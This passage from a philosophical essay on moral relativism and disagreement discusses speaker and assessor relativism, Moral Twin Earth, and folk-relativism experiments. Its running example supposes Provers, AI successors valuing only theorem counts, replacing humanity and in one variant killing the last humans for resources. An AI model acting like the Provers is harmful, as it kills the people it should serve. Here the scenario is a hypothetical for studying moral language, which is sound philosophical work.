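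In 1958 William Frankena objected that arguments of this sort use "reason" sometimes to mean grounds for thinking that a person ought to do something and sometimes to mean a motive. Tilley replies that a reason for a person to act is neither of these. Suppose Pryce, whose moral judgment is reliable, has asked his friends to remind him that he ought to return Rae's stolen ring. His request is evidence that he ought to return it, but not a reason for him to do so. Peg wants to take an English course but does not realize that E101 is the only one. There is a reason for her to enrol in E101, though she has no motive to do so. If "reason" has this meaning throughout, the argument is valid, and an opponent has to deny one of the premises.

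Tilley says that Philippa Foot and Peter Railton deny the first premise because they think people can have moral duties without having any reason to fulfil them. On this view, Ada could say that it is wrong of the Provers to kill. But a Prover could agree and ask why it should care, and she would have no answer that a rational Prover had to accept. Tilley notes that rules of etiquette also apply to people who do not care about them, and Ada presumably wants more from morality than that. Tilley still ends by admitting that he thinks the first premise is false, though he does not argue for this in the paper.

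Kant denied the third premise. If reason itself can motivate, rational beings could have a reason to spare humans without wanting anything that depends on human survival. Ada could then tell the Provers that they ought not to kill and that they have a reason not to. The Provers would also be less rational than the story makes them seem. Kant warned that establishing such demands would take "a special and difficult effort". In 1975 Harman assumed that Kant was wrong, without trying to show that this effort must fail, and put off the full discussion. A Kantian therefore has no reason yet to stop saying that the Provers do wrong.

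## Do humans and successors with other values disagree?

Under speaker relativism, when Ada asserts R and the Prover denies it, her claim is about the length of human history and the Prover's is about the number of theorems. Although they appear to disagree, both claims can be true, and each already believes what the other says.

Philosophers call this the problem of lost disagreement. G. E. Moore raised it in *Ethics* (1912) against the theory that moral claims report the speaker's own feelings, and Dreier accepts that it also arises for speaker relativism. If Dreier says "I do not live in Colorado" and Alastair says "I live in Colorado", nobody thinks they disagree. But if Alastair says that withdrawing from Iraq is wrong and Dreier says that it is not, Dreier takes it as data that they disagree, or at least intend to, and he finds it implausible that they could intend to disagree and fail.

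The problem is awkward for relativists because many cite lasting disputes between communities as evidence for their view. Sodoma (2021), in *Moral Relativism, Metalinguistic Negotiation, and the Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, presents it as a dilemma. If people from different communities really disagree, it seems one of them must be mistaken, so their moral systems are not on a par. If they don't really disagree, their views are compatible, and relativists can no longer say the systems conflict.

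Sodoma adopts a definition from David Plunkett and Tim Sundell, on which two people disagree when neither could take on the other's attitude without ending up with an incoherent set of attitudes. They can be in this state without ever arguing, so it doesn't matter that Ada and the Prover live almost three centuries apart. The attitudes also need not be beliefs. Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, distinguishes disagreement in content, where one person believes something inconsistent with what the other believes, from disagreement over what to do and disagreement over how to use words. Speaker relativists have tried to recover all three. (Assessor relativists such as MacFarlane (2007), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, think they can do better by giving both parties a single content to accept or reject, but Dreier argues that this is not enough for disagreement.)

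### A standard in common

Speakers in different places can disagree about whether something is "here" if they are using the word for an area that includes them both. Dreier mentions this as one defence of speaker relativism, since moral words might likewise refer to a standard the speakers share. Dan López de Sa made a related proposal in 2008, that people who argue about values presuppose that they are alike in the relevant respect. If they are, one person's denial contradicts what the other said.

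López de Sa favours a theory of value derived from David Lewis, on which something is good if and only if we are disposed to value it under appropriately reflective conditions. In López de Sa (2006), *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, "we" means those who are disposed to value the thing in question exactly as the speaker does. Ada may well belong to the same "we" as a neighbour, but she knows that she and the Prover do not belong to the same one, so she cannot sincerely presuppose that they do.

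Marques and García-Carpintero (2014), in *Disagreement about Taste*, show that the difficulty arises even between humans. Two experienced critics differ over whether Noma is a better restaurant than Mugaritz, and they seem to disagree. If each adds "given my present standard", they no longer seem to. Marques and García-Carpintero grant that the critics still feel to some extent that they disagree, even after learning that their standards differ, and do not entirely dismiss the feeling as an illusion, the way we dismiss the impression that two lines are unequal once we have measured them. They conclude that López de Sa's proposal cannot be the full explanation.

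People may still feel that they disagree because they mistakenly presuppose that they share a moral standard. Björnsson and Finlay (2010), in *Metaethical Contextualism Defended*, point out that moral standards may be abstract and hard to apply, so people could reasonably assume that they share one even after a long dispute. This would also explain why the beliefs of a New Guinean headhunter with no outside contact seem to contradict ours less clearly than a nineteenth-century American's do. By the same reasoning, the Prover should seem to contradict Ada even less clearly, which surveys could test.

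### Opposing attitudes

Charles Stevenson compared moral disagreement to a dispute between two friends. One says "Let's go to the cinema tonight" and the other says "No, let's go ..." Neither has said anything false, but they disagree about what to do.

Björnsson and Finlay use this idea to defend contextualism, their name for a view close to speaker relativism. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to turn in Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Björnsson and Finlay accept that if this belief is true relative to the standard Huck grew up with and false relative to ours, it is consistent with our belief that he ought not to turn Jim in. But subscribing to a moral standard partly means preferring that people conform to it, so Huck's belief commits him to favour turning Jim in, and ours commits us to oppose it.

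We also say that Huck's belief is false, and a conflict of preferences does not explain that. Björnsson and Finlay reply that people often respond to something other than what the speaker strictly said. When someone says "I can't believe how healthy John looks", we answer "No, neither can I", not "No, you can't". They also discuss a well-known rescue case. Ten miners are together in one of two shafts, and a flood is coming. The rescuer does not know which shaft they are in and can block only one. If he blocks the right shaft, all ten live. If he blocks the wrong one, all ten drown. If he blocks neither, nine live. With even odds, blocking a shaft saves five on average, so given his information he ought to block neither. A physicist who knows that the miners are in shaft A then arrives and says, "No, you ought to block shaft A."

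Björnsson and Finlay think the physicist is assessing what the rescuer's words would mean given her better information, because that is what matters for saving the miners. She has not shown that he misjudged the information he had. Similarly, when we call Huck's belief false, we are assessing what his words would mean relative to our standard. Ada can assess the Prover's words in the same way. "The replacement is not bad" is false relative to human survival, and she cares about the claim read that way.

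Björnsson and Finlay answer Weatherson's puzzle about "believes" and "knows" much as Silk does, by treating a report of knowledge as partly an endorsement. They add that people who are not trying to pass moral judgment can use "knows" without endorsing the claim. Someone retelling *Huckleberry Finn* might say that Huck knew he ought to tell on Jim but was too humane to do it.

The defence does not require Ada and the Prover to share values, but it achieves less if they don't. The rescuer has a reason to accept the physicist's correction because he wants to save the miners, whereas the Prover has no such reason to accept Ada's. Björnsson and Finlay say that each party to such a dispute is trying to impose its will, and that the demand is only simulated when the other party is out of reach. What Ada says about the Prover would then be a demand she cannot deliver.

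Dreier objects more generally to explaining disagreement by a clash of aims. His examples show that people can disagree when their aims don't clash, and can agree when their aims do.

| Case | Do the two people agree about what people ought to do? | Do their aims clash? |
|---|---|---|
| One wants to spend shared resources on saving whales, and the other wants to spend them on something else | No | Yes |
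| Both have headaches and there is one dose of painkiller; one thinks people ought to endure pain, and the other thinks they ought to take medicine | No | No |
| Both have headaches and there is one dose of painkiller; both think that each of them ought to try to grab it | Yes | Yes |

The dispute over R is like the dispute over whales, because Ada and the Prover rank the same two futures in opposite orders. The killing in the variant could be more like the third case. If the last humans and the Provers both held that every kind of being ought to take whatever it needs, they would agree about what each side ought to do and still fight over the resources.

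Dreier tentatively suggests starting from preferences instead, because they can be incoherent in a way that desires cannot. You can want to give a talk and also dread it without having to give up either attitude. But if you prefer taking the last dumpling to leaving it, and prefer being polite to being rude, you have to revise a preference once you realize that taking it would be rude. Two people might then disagree when neither could add the other's preference to their own without becoming incoherent. By this test, Ada and the Prover disagree, because Ada prefers a future in which humanity carries on and the Prover prefers one in which it does not. The Prover can no longer affect the outcome, but it can still have a preference about it, as people do about the weather. Dreier thinks speaker relativists could adopt this kind of account, though he admits that he cannot explain why preferences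 have to be coherent.

The test seems too easy to pass. Before a game of chess, one player prefers that White win and the other prefers that Black win. Neither could hold both preferences, but the players need not disagree about anything. Ada thinks the Prover is wrong about R, which is a stronger claim than that they are on opposite sides. An account based on preferences therefore needs a way to distinguish moral preferences from a player's preference for winning. Saying that moral preferences respond to a standard both parties accept does not help with the Prover.

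### Arguing over the word

Plunkett and Sundell suggest that people in some disputes are negotiating over how to use a word. Sportswriters might know everything about the racehorse Secretariat and still argue over whether he was a great athlete. They are arguing about what should count as an athlete, and they care because the word affects whom people admire and reward. Ada and the Prover might similarly be arguing about what should count as "bad".

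Sodoma favours this approach because it explains how moral disagreement can give people a reason to reconsider. If two friends split a restaurant bill equally and one calculates $43 each while the other calculates $45, both should check their arithmetic, but people who differ over whether licorice is tasty need not check anything. Sodoma thinks moral disagreements, even between communities, give more reason to reconsider than disagreements about licorice do. She objects that some relativists cannot explain this because they treat moral disagreement as always faultless. If the parties are negotiating over a word, each may learn that the other has good reasons to use it differently.

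Such a negotiation has a point only if both sides care how people use the word "bad". Ada and the engineers who might build the Provers do care, because people around them use it when deciding what to fund and what to forbid. The Prover gains nothing by changing how anyone uses the word, and in 2300 there are no English speakers left to persuade.

Marques and García-Carpintero doubt that negotiation over words fully explains the feeling of disagreement about taste, and they add that people are disposed to coordinate with one another in practice. For values generally, this would explain why people keep arguing after they discover that their standards differ, since they still have to live together. In the basic case, Ada and the Prover have nothing to coordinate. In the variant, the last humans and the Provers have resources to divide, but they could bargain over these without settling what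 "bad" means.

Harman proposed another way of speaking in *Moral Relativism and Moral Objectivity*, his 1996 book with Judith Jarvis Thomson. A relativist may project her own standard onto the world and talk as if it were the single true morality, while admitting that this is only a way of talking. Harman calls such talk quasi-absolute and writes its moral words in capitals. Ada can say that the replacement is BAD and the Prover can deny it, however little they have in common, because each speaks as if there were only one standard. But a relativist can say only that their disagreement consists in opposing attitudes. Quasi-absolute talk gives Ada a convenient way to express her opposition, but it doesn't show that her opposition differs from a chess player's.

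### Does the Prover have a word for "bad"?

The example so far assumes that the Prover speaks English. Suppose instead that the Provers have their own word, "zad", which they apply to whatever reduces the number of theorems proved. They avoid zad outcomes and discourage one another from causing them. A translator has to decide whether "zad" means "bad".

In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a thought experiment, Moral Twin Earth, to criticize Richard Boyd's theory of meaning. Boyd holds, roughly, that a word refers to whatever property tends over time to cause people to say true things with it. Suppose that what humans call "right" depends, through this kind of causal process, on the consequences of acts. On another planet, people much like us also use the word "right" to assess acts and decide what to do. They feel guilt more readily and sympathy less readily than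 we do, and their use of the word depends on certain duties rather than consequences. Boyd's theory implies that "right" has different meanings on the two planets.

This would be the correct result for a word like "water". If the stuff in another planet's rivers were chemically different from ours, its inhabitants could call it "water" without disagreeing with us. Horgan and Timmons think moral words are different. If we argued with the planet's people about what is right, it would seem that we really disagreed, and that neither side should be satisfied that the other merely used "right" in another sense. Their argument is also a problem for speaker relativists, who think the two sides' claims have different contents.

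The thought experiment gives weaker support for translating "zad" as "bad". The people on the other planet deliberate, blame and feel guilt, so they use their word in most of the ways we use ours. The Provers have no feelings, and "zad" resembles "bad" only in guiding what they do. Dogramaci distrusts intuitions even about humans, and finds it unclear whether ancient Egyptians and Aztecs disagreed over whether it was "permissible" to remove the heart from a human sacrifice.

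Dogramaci thinks we need a theory of what gives a belief its content. One approach, which he calls Truth-Max, is a version of the principle of charity. It holds that, within certain limits, the correct interpretation of a creature is the one that makes the most of its beliefs true. If we translate "zad" as "bad", and the replacement of humanity really is bad, then the Provers have many false beliefs about what matters most to them. If we translate it as "theorem-reducing", nearly all of those beliefs are true, so Truth-Max favours this translation.

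Charity therefore limits how far moral beliefs can diverge, but not how differently the Provers can act. The more their judgments about what is zad differ from ours about what is bad, the less reason we have to think theirs are about badness.

Dogramaci defends moral realism against the worry that, if many communities hold conflicting moralities, each has little chance of having found the true one. He argues that each community has its own moral concepts, which correctly apply to the things it typically applies them to. Similarly, the Aztecs had a concept of avocados and the Egyptians had a concept of olives, and neither was mistaken about the other's food. On this view, Ada's standard helps explain which concept she has but is not part of what she says. R can be true whatever the Provers value, and their claim that the replacement is not zad can also be true. Dogramaci prefers this view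 to relativism partly because relativists such as Sharon Street hold that a perfectly coherent Caligula would have no reason to stop torturing people.

His view also divides up the disagreements differently. Individuals defer to their community about what moral words mean, so a racist congressman cannot make his opinions true by having a private concept. Ada and Faggella presumably belong to one community, in which case they disagree about replacement and one of them is mistaken. Ada and the Prover, by contrast, do not disagree in content. Dogramaci concedes that the boundaries of a moral community are hard to specify. If the Provers had learned "bad" from humans and still deferred to human usage, they would have the human concept, and their denial of R would contradict Ada's assertion of it.

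Under another version of charity, humans and successors might really disagree. David Lewis held that the correct interpretation of a creature is the one that makes its beliefs and actions most rational. Robbie Williams argues that, on this approach, rival moral communities can share concepts and really disagree. A supporter of this view could say that "zad" means "bad" because it plays the same part in guiding rational action. Dogramaci replies that the approach can't settle whether the communities share concepts until we know what counts as evidence for a moral belief. If the evidence is moral intuition, and the two communities' intuitions involve different concepts, their beliefs should too. Whether "zad" means "bad" therefore depends on an unsettled question about how beliefs get their content.

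### Two agents, two questions

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, took up the same issue in two blog posts in 2008. *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* is a fable about creatures who care above all about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size. They argue over which sizes are correct and cannot say what makes them so, but the reader can see that the correct sizes are prime numbers. Some of the creatures expect any sufficiently intelligent machine to build correct heaps, but a machine could know which numbers are prime without having the goal of building such heaps.

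In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky argues that a machine built to maximize paperclips and one built to maximize pencils do not disagree about anything. They act differently because they have different goals, and apart from those goals there is no "should" for them to disagree about. The same goes for humans and the creatures that sort pebbles into prime-numbered heaps. We ask what is right while they ask which heaps are prime, so we can accept their answer without changing ours.

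On Yudkowsky's view, the Prover is not mistaken about what is bad, because it was never trying to find out. It can predict which outcomes Ada will call bad, and she can predict which outcomes it will call zad, but Ada acts on what is bad and the Prover acts on what is zad. Dogramaci would also say that they do not disagree in content, but he appeals to what gives a community's words their meaning, while Yudkowsky appeals to what the agents are built to pursue.

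Yudkowsky does not think most human disputes are like this. He considers it extreme to treat another human as merely an agent with different goals. He says even a psychopath shares a moral frame of reference with other humans if, once fully informed, they would choose to take a pill that removed the condition. People who share such a frame can be wrong about what it implies, so they have something to disagree about.

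Yudkowsky's example does not show how many humans share a frame in this sense, which is an empirical question. Some moral disputes come from ignorance or poor reasoning, but others might persist however much the people involved learned. Suppose Faggella, fully informed, would still want a superior species to replace us and would refuse any pill that changed his mind. He would then fail Yudkowsky's test, so Ada could not use it to show that she and Faggella disagree about whether replacement is bad. Dogramaci could still say that they disagree, because he relies on their shared language rather than on what either would choose.

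### Conflict over what happens

Some relativists accept that people from different communities do not really disagree. Sodoma discusses two, Carol Rovane and J. David Velleman, who both hold that such people's views are still incompatible. Rovane thinks the claims of people from different communities have no logical relations to each other, so nobody can combine them into a single view. Velleman thinks a practical disagreement remains. Sodoma objects that Rovane has to revise logic to suit her theory, and that Velleman does not develop his suggestion.

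Ada and the Prover want incompatible things, because humanity cannot both carry on and die out by 2300. This is true whether or not we decide that they disagree, and however we translate "zad". In the variant, humans and Provers cannot both use the same resources, so they would compete for them even if they agreed about every moral question.

Whether Ada and the Prover disagree affects what argument can achieve. If the Prover is mistaken about badness, Ada might in principle show it the mistake, though it might not care. If it is answering a different question, she has no mistake to point out, and humans need some other protection, such as a bargain or a decision not to build the Provers.

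It also affects what Ada can learn. If a billion Provers deny R because the replacement does not reduce the number of theorems, she has no reason to reconsider, since she never claimed that it did. But if she judged replacement by welfare, and Provers who had studied human history reported that most human lives had contained far more pain than she thought, she would have to reconsider.

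## What do ordinary people say when the other judge is an alien?

Some of the arguments so far rest on what sounds right to a philosopher. Dreier takes it as data that people with different standards can disagree, and Harman trusts his own sense of when "ought" sounds odd. Experimenters have asked non-philosophers related questions. They typically describe two people who make opposite moral judgments about the same act, and ask whether at least one must be mistaken.

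*Folk Moral Relativism* (Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, 2011) reviews earlier studies in which most people said that only one side of a moral disagreement could be right. In one study, by Shaun Nichols, John says it is okay to hit people just because you feel like it, and Fred says it is not. About 78% of participants said that one was right and the other wrong, and the rest said there was no fact of the matter. Cecilia Wainryb and colleagues asked children about two girls who disagreed over hitting and kicking. All the five- and seven-year-olds, and 94% of the nine-year-olds, said that only one girl could be right.

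Sarkissian and colleagues suspected that people gave these answers because they imagined two judges much like themselves. If one person says that January is a winter month and another denies it, an American will probably think one of them is wrong. She may change her mind if she learns that one of them lives in Australia.

### Sam, the Mamilons and the Pentars

Their first study used 223 students at Baruch College in New York. The students read about Horace, who kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive, and Dylan, who tests a new knife by stabbing a random passerby. A classmate thinks the act is wrong, and another judge thinks it is permissible. Each student read about one of three such judges:

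- Sam, an ordinary student at the same college who likes watching football.
- A Mamilon, from an invented Amazonian tribe with a traditional warrior culture.
- A Pentar, from an extraterrestrial species with no interest in friendship or love, whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe.

The Pentars are very like the Provers, with pentagons in place of theorems. The students rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that at least one judge must be wrong. The mean was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar. Answers varied widely in each group, with standard deviations of about 2 points, so many students did not follow the trend.

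A repeat with 151 students in Singapore found the same trend, but weaker. The choice of judge explained about 4% of the variation in answers, compared with 16% in New York. In another study, 61 students at the College of Charleston read about all three judges, and their ratings still fell as the judges became more alien. When people see cases like these together, they tend to stop rating them differently if they think the difference is a bias, so these students seem to have thought it was justified.

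Two studies at Duke University tested whether people would excuse a Mamilon from error on any subject, not just morality. In the first, 88 students considered either moral cases, such as a man who robs the Red Cross to pay for a second holiday, or factual ones, such as whether Napoleon rode into battle on a horse or flew in by helicopter. Mean agreement that someone must be wrong was 3.3 for the moral cases and 5.5 for the factual ones. In the second, 90 students rated their agreement either that one belief must be incorrect or that one judge must lack a good reason for their belief. For the moral cases, the means were 2.9 for "incorrect" and 4.4 for "no good reason", so the students were not treating "incorrect" as a synonym for "unjustified".

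### Disagreement without error

Many philosophers think that if Ada and the Prover disagree, at least one of them must have said something false. Khoo and Knobe (2018), in *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, tested whether ordinary people accept this inference. They recruited 248 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. In one version of the study's story, Sam says Dylan did nothing morally wrong, and Jim overhears and says, "No, Dylan did do something morally wrong." In other versions, Jim interrupts two Amazonians or two extraterrestrials. Some participants rated whether at least one judgment must be incorrect, and others rated whether it was appropriate for Jim to say "No".

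A second experiment, with 521 people, left out Jim's "No", and some participants were asked directly whether the two speakers disagree. The table gives the mean ratings, all on scales from 1 to 7.

| Study and statement | Same culture | Amazonian tribe | Extraterrestrial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkissian and colleagues, New York: at least one must be wrong | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Sarkissian and colleagues, Charleston: at least one must be wrong | 5.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
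| Khoo and Knobe, first experiment: at least one must be incorrect | 5.1 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Khoo and Knobe, first experiment: "No" is appropriate | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Khoo and Knobe, second experiment: at least one must be incorrect | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Khoo and Knobe, second experiment: they disagree | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

People still said that Jim and the extraterrestrial disagreed, but were less sure that either was incorrect. A third experiment, with 299 people, found no such gap when the extraterrestrial said that Napoleon went into battle on a helicopter. Participants mostly agreed that Jim could say "No" (5.6) and that someone must be incorrect (5.2).

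These results help speaker relativists with the problem of lost disagreement. If ordinary people allow that two speakers can disagree without either being incorrect, a theory that implies the same is not obviously at odds with how we talk. But the ratings of "incorrect" for extraterrestrials are close to 4, the midpoint of the scale, which suggests that people were divided or unsure. Each participant also answered only one of the questions, so the experiments do not show how many people would say both that the speakers disagree and that neither is incorrect. Finally, Jim is arguing with someone in front of him, while Ada and the Prover never meet. Khoo and Knobe say that people disagree, in their sense of the word, only if they are in a conversation.

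They explain the results by treating a moral claim as partly a proposal about which norms the people in a conversation should adopt. Jim and the extraterrestrial make incompatible proposals, but if nothing has yet settled which norms apply, neither has said anything true or false. This differs from the alternative participants were offered in the question about error, which was that both judges "could actually be correct".

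### Whose standard do the answers follow?

In *The Empirical Case for Folk Indexical Moral Relativism*, Beebe (2021) argues that most of these questions cannot distinguish objectivists from relativists. The two girls in Wainryb's study presumably belong to the same culture, so a cultural relativist would also say that only one of them is right. Similarly, if two Americans disagree about which side of the road to drive on in America, only one can be right, even though the rule is a convention. Following Khoo and Knobe, he takes the questions to measure only whether people think the two judgments can both be true.

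People's answers depend on more than cultural distance. Beebe and his collaborators surveyed people in the United States, China, Poland and Ecuador. Participants were more likely to say that someone must be mistaken when they held a strong opinion, when they thought their society largely agreed, and when the issue was a wrong act rather than a good one.

Beebe thinks that speaker relativism explains this pattern better than its rivals do:

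- If moral words had the same content for everyone, people should always say that one judge is mistaken.
- If "wrong" only reported the speaker's disapproval, people should never say so.
- If assessor relativism were correct, participants would judge both claims by their own standard. They condemn the stabbing, so they should say that the Pentar is mistaken.
- If the content of "wrong" depends on the standard in force where the speaker is, people should say so when the two judges share a standard and hesitate when they do not.

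The pattern does not fit every kind of speaker relativism. Sam thinks Dylan's stabbing is permissible, so his personal standard apparently permits it. If that standard determined what he meant, he could be right, yet most participants said that someone must be wrong. Khoo and Knobe's explanation uses the norms of the speaker's culture, and they accept that Dreier's version would need some modification to predict this response. Dreier might reply that participants think Sam shares their standard but has misapplied it. Ayars and Nichols report in *Rational learners and metaethics* (2020) that people who reject universal moral truth still tend to regard highly atypical positions as mistaken. Sam's view is highly atypical among American students, whereas a Pentar's may be normal among Pentars.

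By this reasoning, people should be more willing to say that one side is mistaken when Ada and Faggella disagree than when Ada and the Prover do. They may hesitate even with Ada and Faggella, because humans disagree about replacement far more than about stabbing strangers.

Sarkissian and colleagues also checked whether the answers depend on who acts. They told 118 students that the killer and the stabber were either American or Algerian, and again varied the judge. The students' answers clearly depended on the judge but not, overall, on the nationality of the person who acted. When everyone involved was local, the students were especially likely to say that someone must be wrong. These results are evidence that ordinary people do not hold the version of relativism Kagan discusses, in which the code of the agent's society determines what the agent may do.

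In Harman's Martian test, by contrast, the aliens themselves act. In the experiments by Sarkissian and colleagues and by Khoo and Knobe, the extraterrestrial was never the killer and the judge was never an AI. The experiments are therefore only indirect evidence about the variant, in which the Provers both kill the last humans and approve of the killing, and even weaker evidence about R, which concerns an outcome rather than an act.

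### Did the alien understand the stabbing?

A participant could say that both judges are right without being a relativist. She might think a Mamilon would picture the stabbing as a ritual the victim had consented to, or as punishment for a crime, in which case the two judges would be talking about different acts. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, raised this objection, repeated the experiment, and asked participants how they thought the distant judge had understood the act. They found the same pattern as before, but participants' answers to the new question supported the objection. When they changed the design to address this, participants were much more inclined to say that only one judge was right. The earlier check on "good reason" does not answer the objection, since a Mamilon who imagined a willing victim would be saying something true about the act he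 had in mind.

Sousa and colleagues conclude that people regard a harmful act as objectively wrong if they see it as unjust. Ada and the Prover agree about the facts, so their case is closer to the improved design than to the original. If people think it unjust to kill the last humans for their resources, they should say a Prover who approves of it is mistaken. The hypothesis makes no prediction about R in the basic case, where the last humans die without violence and there may be no unjust act to judge. Some people might also doubt that a being without feelings could fully understand a killing, however many facts it knew.

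Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, list ten ways in which earlier studies may have failed to measure beliefs about objective moral truth, and they call the stories used by Sarkissian and colleagues unrealistic or humorous. They complain that many studies leave out possible answers. For example, someone who thinks all moral claims are false would agree that at least one judge must be wrong, and so would look like an objectivist.

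In their own study, the researchers explained the difference between making a moral judgment and describing what morality is, and checked that participants had understood it. They discarded 55 of 172 participants for reasons such as failing attention checks or copying explanations from Wikipedia. The remaining 117 chose among answers that matched different theories. They denied objective moral truth in 77% of their responses about morality in general and 89% of those about particular claims. For particular claims, the most common response, at 42%, was that individuals' own moral beliefs determine what is true, while 24% of responses favored cultural relativism.

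In these cases, many participants said that both people were right even though the two came from the same culture, which is hard to reconcile with the answers about Sam. The choice of answers may partly explain this. Three of the four initial answers in the disagreement task counted against objective truth, so someone answering at random would pick one of those 75% of the time. Pölzler and Wright acknowledge this imbalance, but reply that they required written explanations and that people in a separate study gave mostly objectivist answers to the same kind of task about science.

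Even so, only 2% of responses treated the wrongness of racial discrimination in hiring as objective. This is surprising if people are objectivists about unjust harm, as Sousa and colleagues think. According to Moss et al. (2025), the broader research shows that people treat some moral issues as objective and others as relative, and that social distance is only one of several influences.

### What the answers can show about meaning

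Khoo and Knobe use the word "here" to explain how a mistaken answer can still be evidence about meaning. Suppose one speaker says, "The speed of light here is 186,000 miles per second", and a speaker elsewhere says it is different there. People who know no physics might say that both could be right. They would be mistaken, because the speed is the same in both places, but their answer would show that they understand "here" to refer to the speaker's location.

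Answers about Dylan may be evidence about what "wrong" means in the same way. If the word's meaning alone guaranteed that "Dylan did something wrong" and "Dylan did nothing wrong" could not both be true, competent speakers should notice this, whoever the judges were. Khoo and Knobe think their participants' hesitation is some evidence against the theory that it does. The evidence is not conclusive, because people's explicit opinions about morality might override their grasp of the word, or they might not take "incorrect" to mean false.

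The same example shows why the answers cannot establish moral relativism. "Bad" might take its standard from the speaker's situation even though every situation supplies the same standard, just as light has the same speed everywhere. The philosopher Michael Smith argues that fully informed and perfectly rational people would all arrive at the same values. He could accept everything Khoo and Knobe say about language and still hold that participants who excuse the Pentar are wrong about morality. A unanimous verdict against the Pentar would not refute relativism either, since everyone might be mistaken.

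The answers also change for reasons unrelated to whether relativism is true. Beebe cites an experiment by Matthew Fisher and colleagues in which some participants expected to compete in an argument and others expected to learn from the other person. Those who expected to compete were more likely to say that one side must be mistaken.

The experiments do matter to one argument for moral realism. David McNaughton and others argue that we experience moral value as independent of our beliefs and feelings, and that we should presume things are as we experience them until we have reason to think otherwise. Pölzler and Wright say their results may undermine this presumption and even favour its opposite. But if Sousa and colleagues are right, people experience unjust harm as objectively wrong, and the realist can keep the presumption for the killing in the variant, though not necessarily for R.

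## What changes if truth depends on who is assessing?

Under speaker relativism, Ada's claim in 2026 includes her own standard, so her assertion of R stays true no matter who considers it later. Assessor relativists think the Prover denies the same claim that Ada asserts, and that its truth depends on the standard of whoever is judging it. On their view, Ada's assertion is true when judged by her standard in 2026 and false when judged by the Prover's in 2300.

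In *Assessment Sensitivity*, MacFarlane (2014) works out what it would take for truth to depend on who is assessing. His main examples are everyday words such as "tasty", "might" and "knows", so applying the theory to R extends his work.

### Contexts of assessment

An utterance has one context of use, the situation in which someone makes it, but indefinitely many contexts of assessment, the situations from which someone could judge it. MacFarlane holds that none of these contexts of assessment is the correct one, and that the speaker's intentions do not determine one. A sentence is assessment-sensitive if its truth depends on some feature of the context of assessment.

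MacFarlane invents a word, "noy", to show what it means for truth to depend on who is assessing. "Now" refers to the time at which someone speaks, and "noy" to the time at which someone assesses what the speaker said. Suppose Jim is hungry at noon but not at two o'clock. "Jim is hungry now", said at noon, is true whenever anyone assesses it. "Jim is hungry noy", said at noon, is true for someone who assesses it at noon and false for someone who assesses it at two. MacFarlane admits that it is hard to find a use for "noy", but the word is intelligible, and he thinks some English words depend on the assessor in a similar way.

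He states the relativist's truth rule for words of aesthetic praise. Under the same rule, with a moral standard instead of an aesthetic one, R, as used at context c1 and assessed from context c2, is true if and only if it is true at the world of c1 by the moral standard of the assessor in c2.

The speaker's context still determines which facts are assessed. If you call a plate of fresh pasta tasty at noon and it has hardened by three o'clock, a later assessor has to judge the flavour it had at noon. Similarly, a Prover that assesses R has to consider the replacement Ada was talking about, and supplies only the standard for judging it.

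A theory can mention standards without being relativist. MacFarlane imagines a language with the phrase "by any aesthetic standard". To explain that phrase, we have to say which things are beautiful by which standards. We could then add that a plain remark about beauty is true if and only if it is true by God's standard, so nobody's taste would affect whether it is true. Speaker relativists use the speaker's standard instead of God's, and assessor relativists use the assessor's.

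### A shared claim and the speaker's standard

Someone can agree that Ada and the Prover are considering the same claim and still hold that the speaker's standard settles whether an assertion of it is true. MacFarlane calls this view nonindexical contextualism, and Brogaard defends a version of it for moral words. Some philosophers treat tense similarly. They think that "Socrates is sitting" has the same content whenever anyone says it, and that this content is true at some times and false at others. On this view, the time of speaking settles whether the speaker is right, even though the time is not part of what the speaker says.

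The table applies the three theories to R. The Prover denies R in the story, so the last two rows describe a hypothetical case in which it utters R.

| Who utters R | Who assesses it | Speaker relativism | Nonindexical contextualism | Assessor relativism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Ada | True | True | True |
| Ada | The Prover | True | True | False |
| The Prover | Ada | False | False | True |
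| The Prover | The Prover | False | False | False |

Speaker relativism and nonindexical contextualism give the same truth values but differ about content. Nonindexical contextualists and assessor relativists both hold that the content is the same for everyone, so they can easily explain why the Prover's archive correctly records that Ada said humanity's replacement was bad.

MacFarlane also considers the idea that what a speaker said varies with the assessor. On that view, the Prover could correctly insist that Ada had claimed there would be fewer theorems. Ada would deny it, and we normally let speakers settle what they meant. MacFarlane therefore prefers to say that the claim stays the same and its truth varies with the assessor.

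Nonindexical contextualists can explain why Ada calls the Prover's belief false. In everyday English, to call a claim false is just to disagree with it, and Ada disagrees with the Prover's belief that the replacement is not bad. But she would also have to concede that this belief is accurate, in MacFarlane's sense that its content is true by the standard that matters for that belief. MacFarlane calls this "faux disagreement" in *Relativism and Disagreement*. For example, in the morning I can say that it is false that it is night, but I don't disagree with someone who said eight hours earlier that it was night.

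### Kinds of disagreement

MacFarlane thinks people can disagree in several ways, and that we should ask which of them a given dispute involves. He does not try to settle which disputes are "real" disagreements.

Plunkett and Sundell define one kind of disagreement, in which neither person could coherently add the other's attitude to their own. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 70% disagrees in this sense with one who puts it at 80%. People with different preferences also disagree in this sense, even when they are happy with each other. Jane may like Bob's company best while Bob likes Jane's best, and neither could adopt the other's preference without changing their own.

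People can also have desires that cannot both be satisfied. Alvin and Melvin each want to eat the only cupcake. Each could share the other's attitude, since it is the same as his own, but only one of them can have what he wants.

MacFarlane's case for assessor relativism depends on a further kind of disagreement, "preclusion of joint accuracy", in which the accuracy of one person's belief rules out the accuracy of the other's. He needs this category because two people can both be right even when no one person could consistently hold both their beliefs. Suppose Andy thinks "I am eating a sandwich" and David thinks "I am not eating a sandwich." If these thoughts have opposite contents, neither man could consistently hold both, but both thoughts are accurate if Andy is eating a sandwich and David is not.

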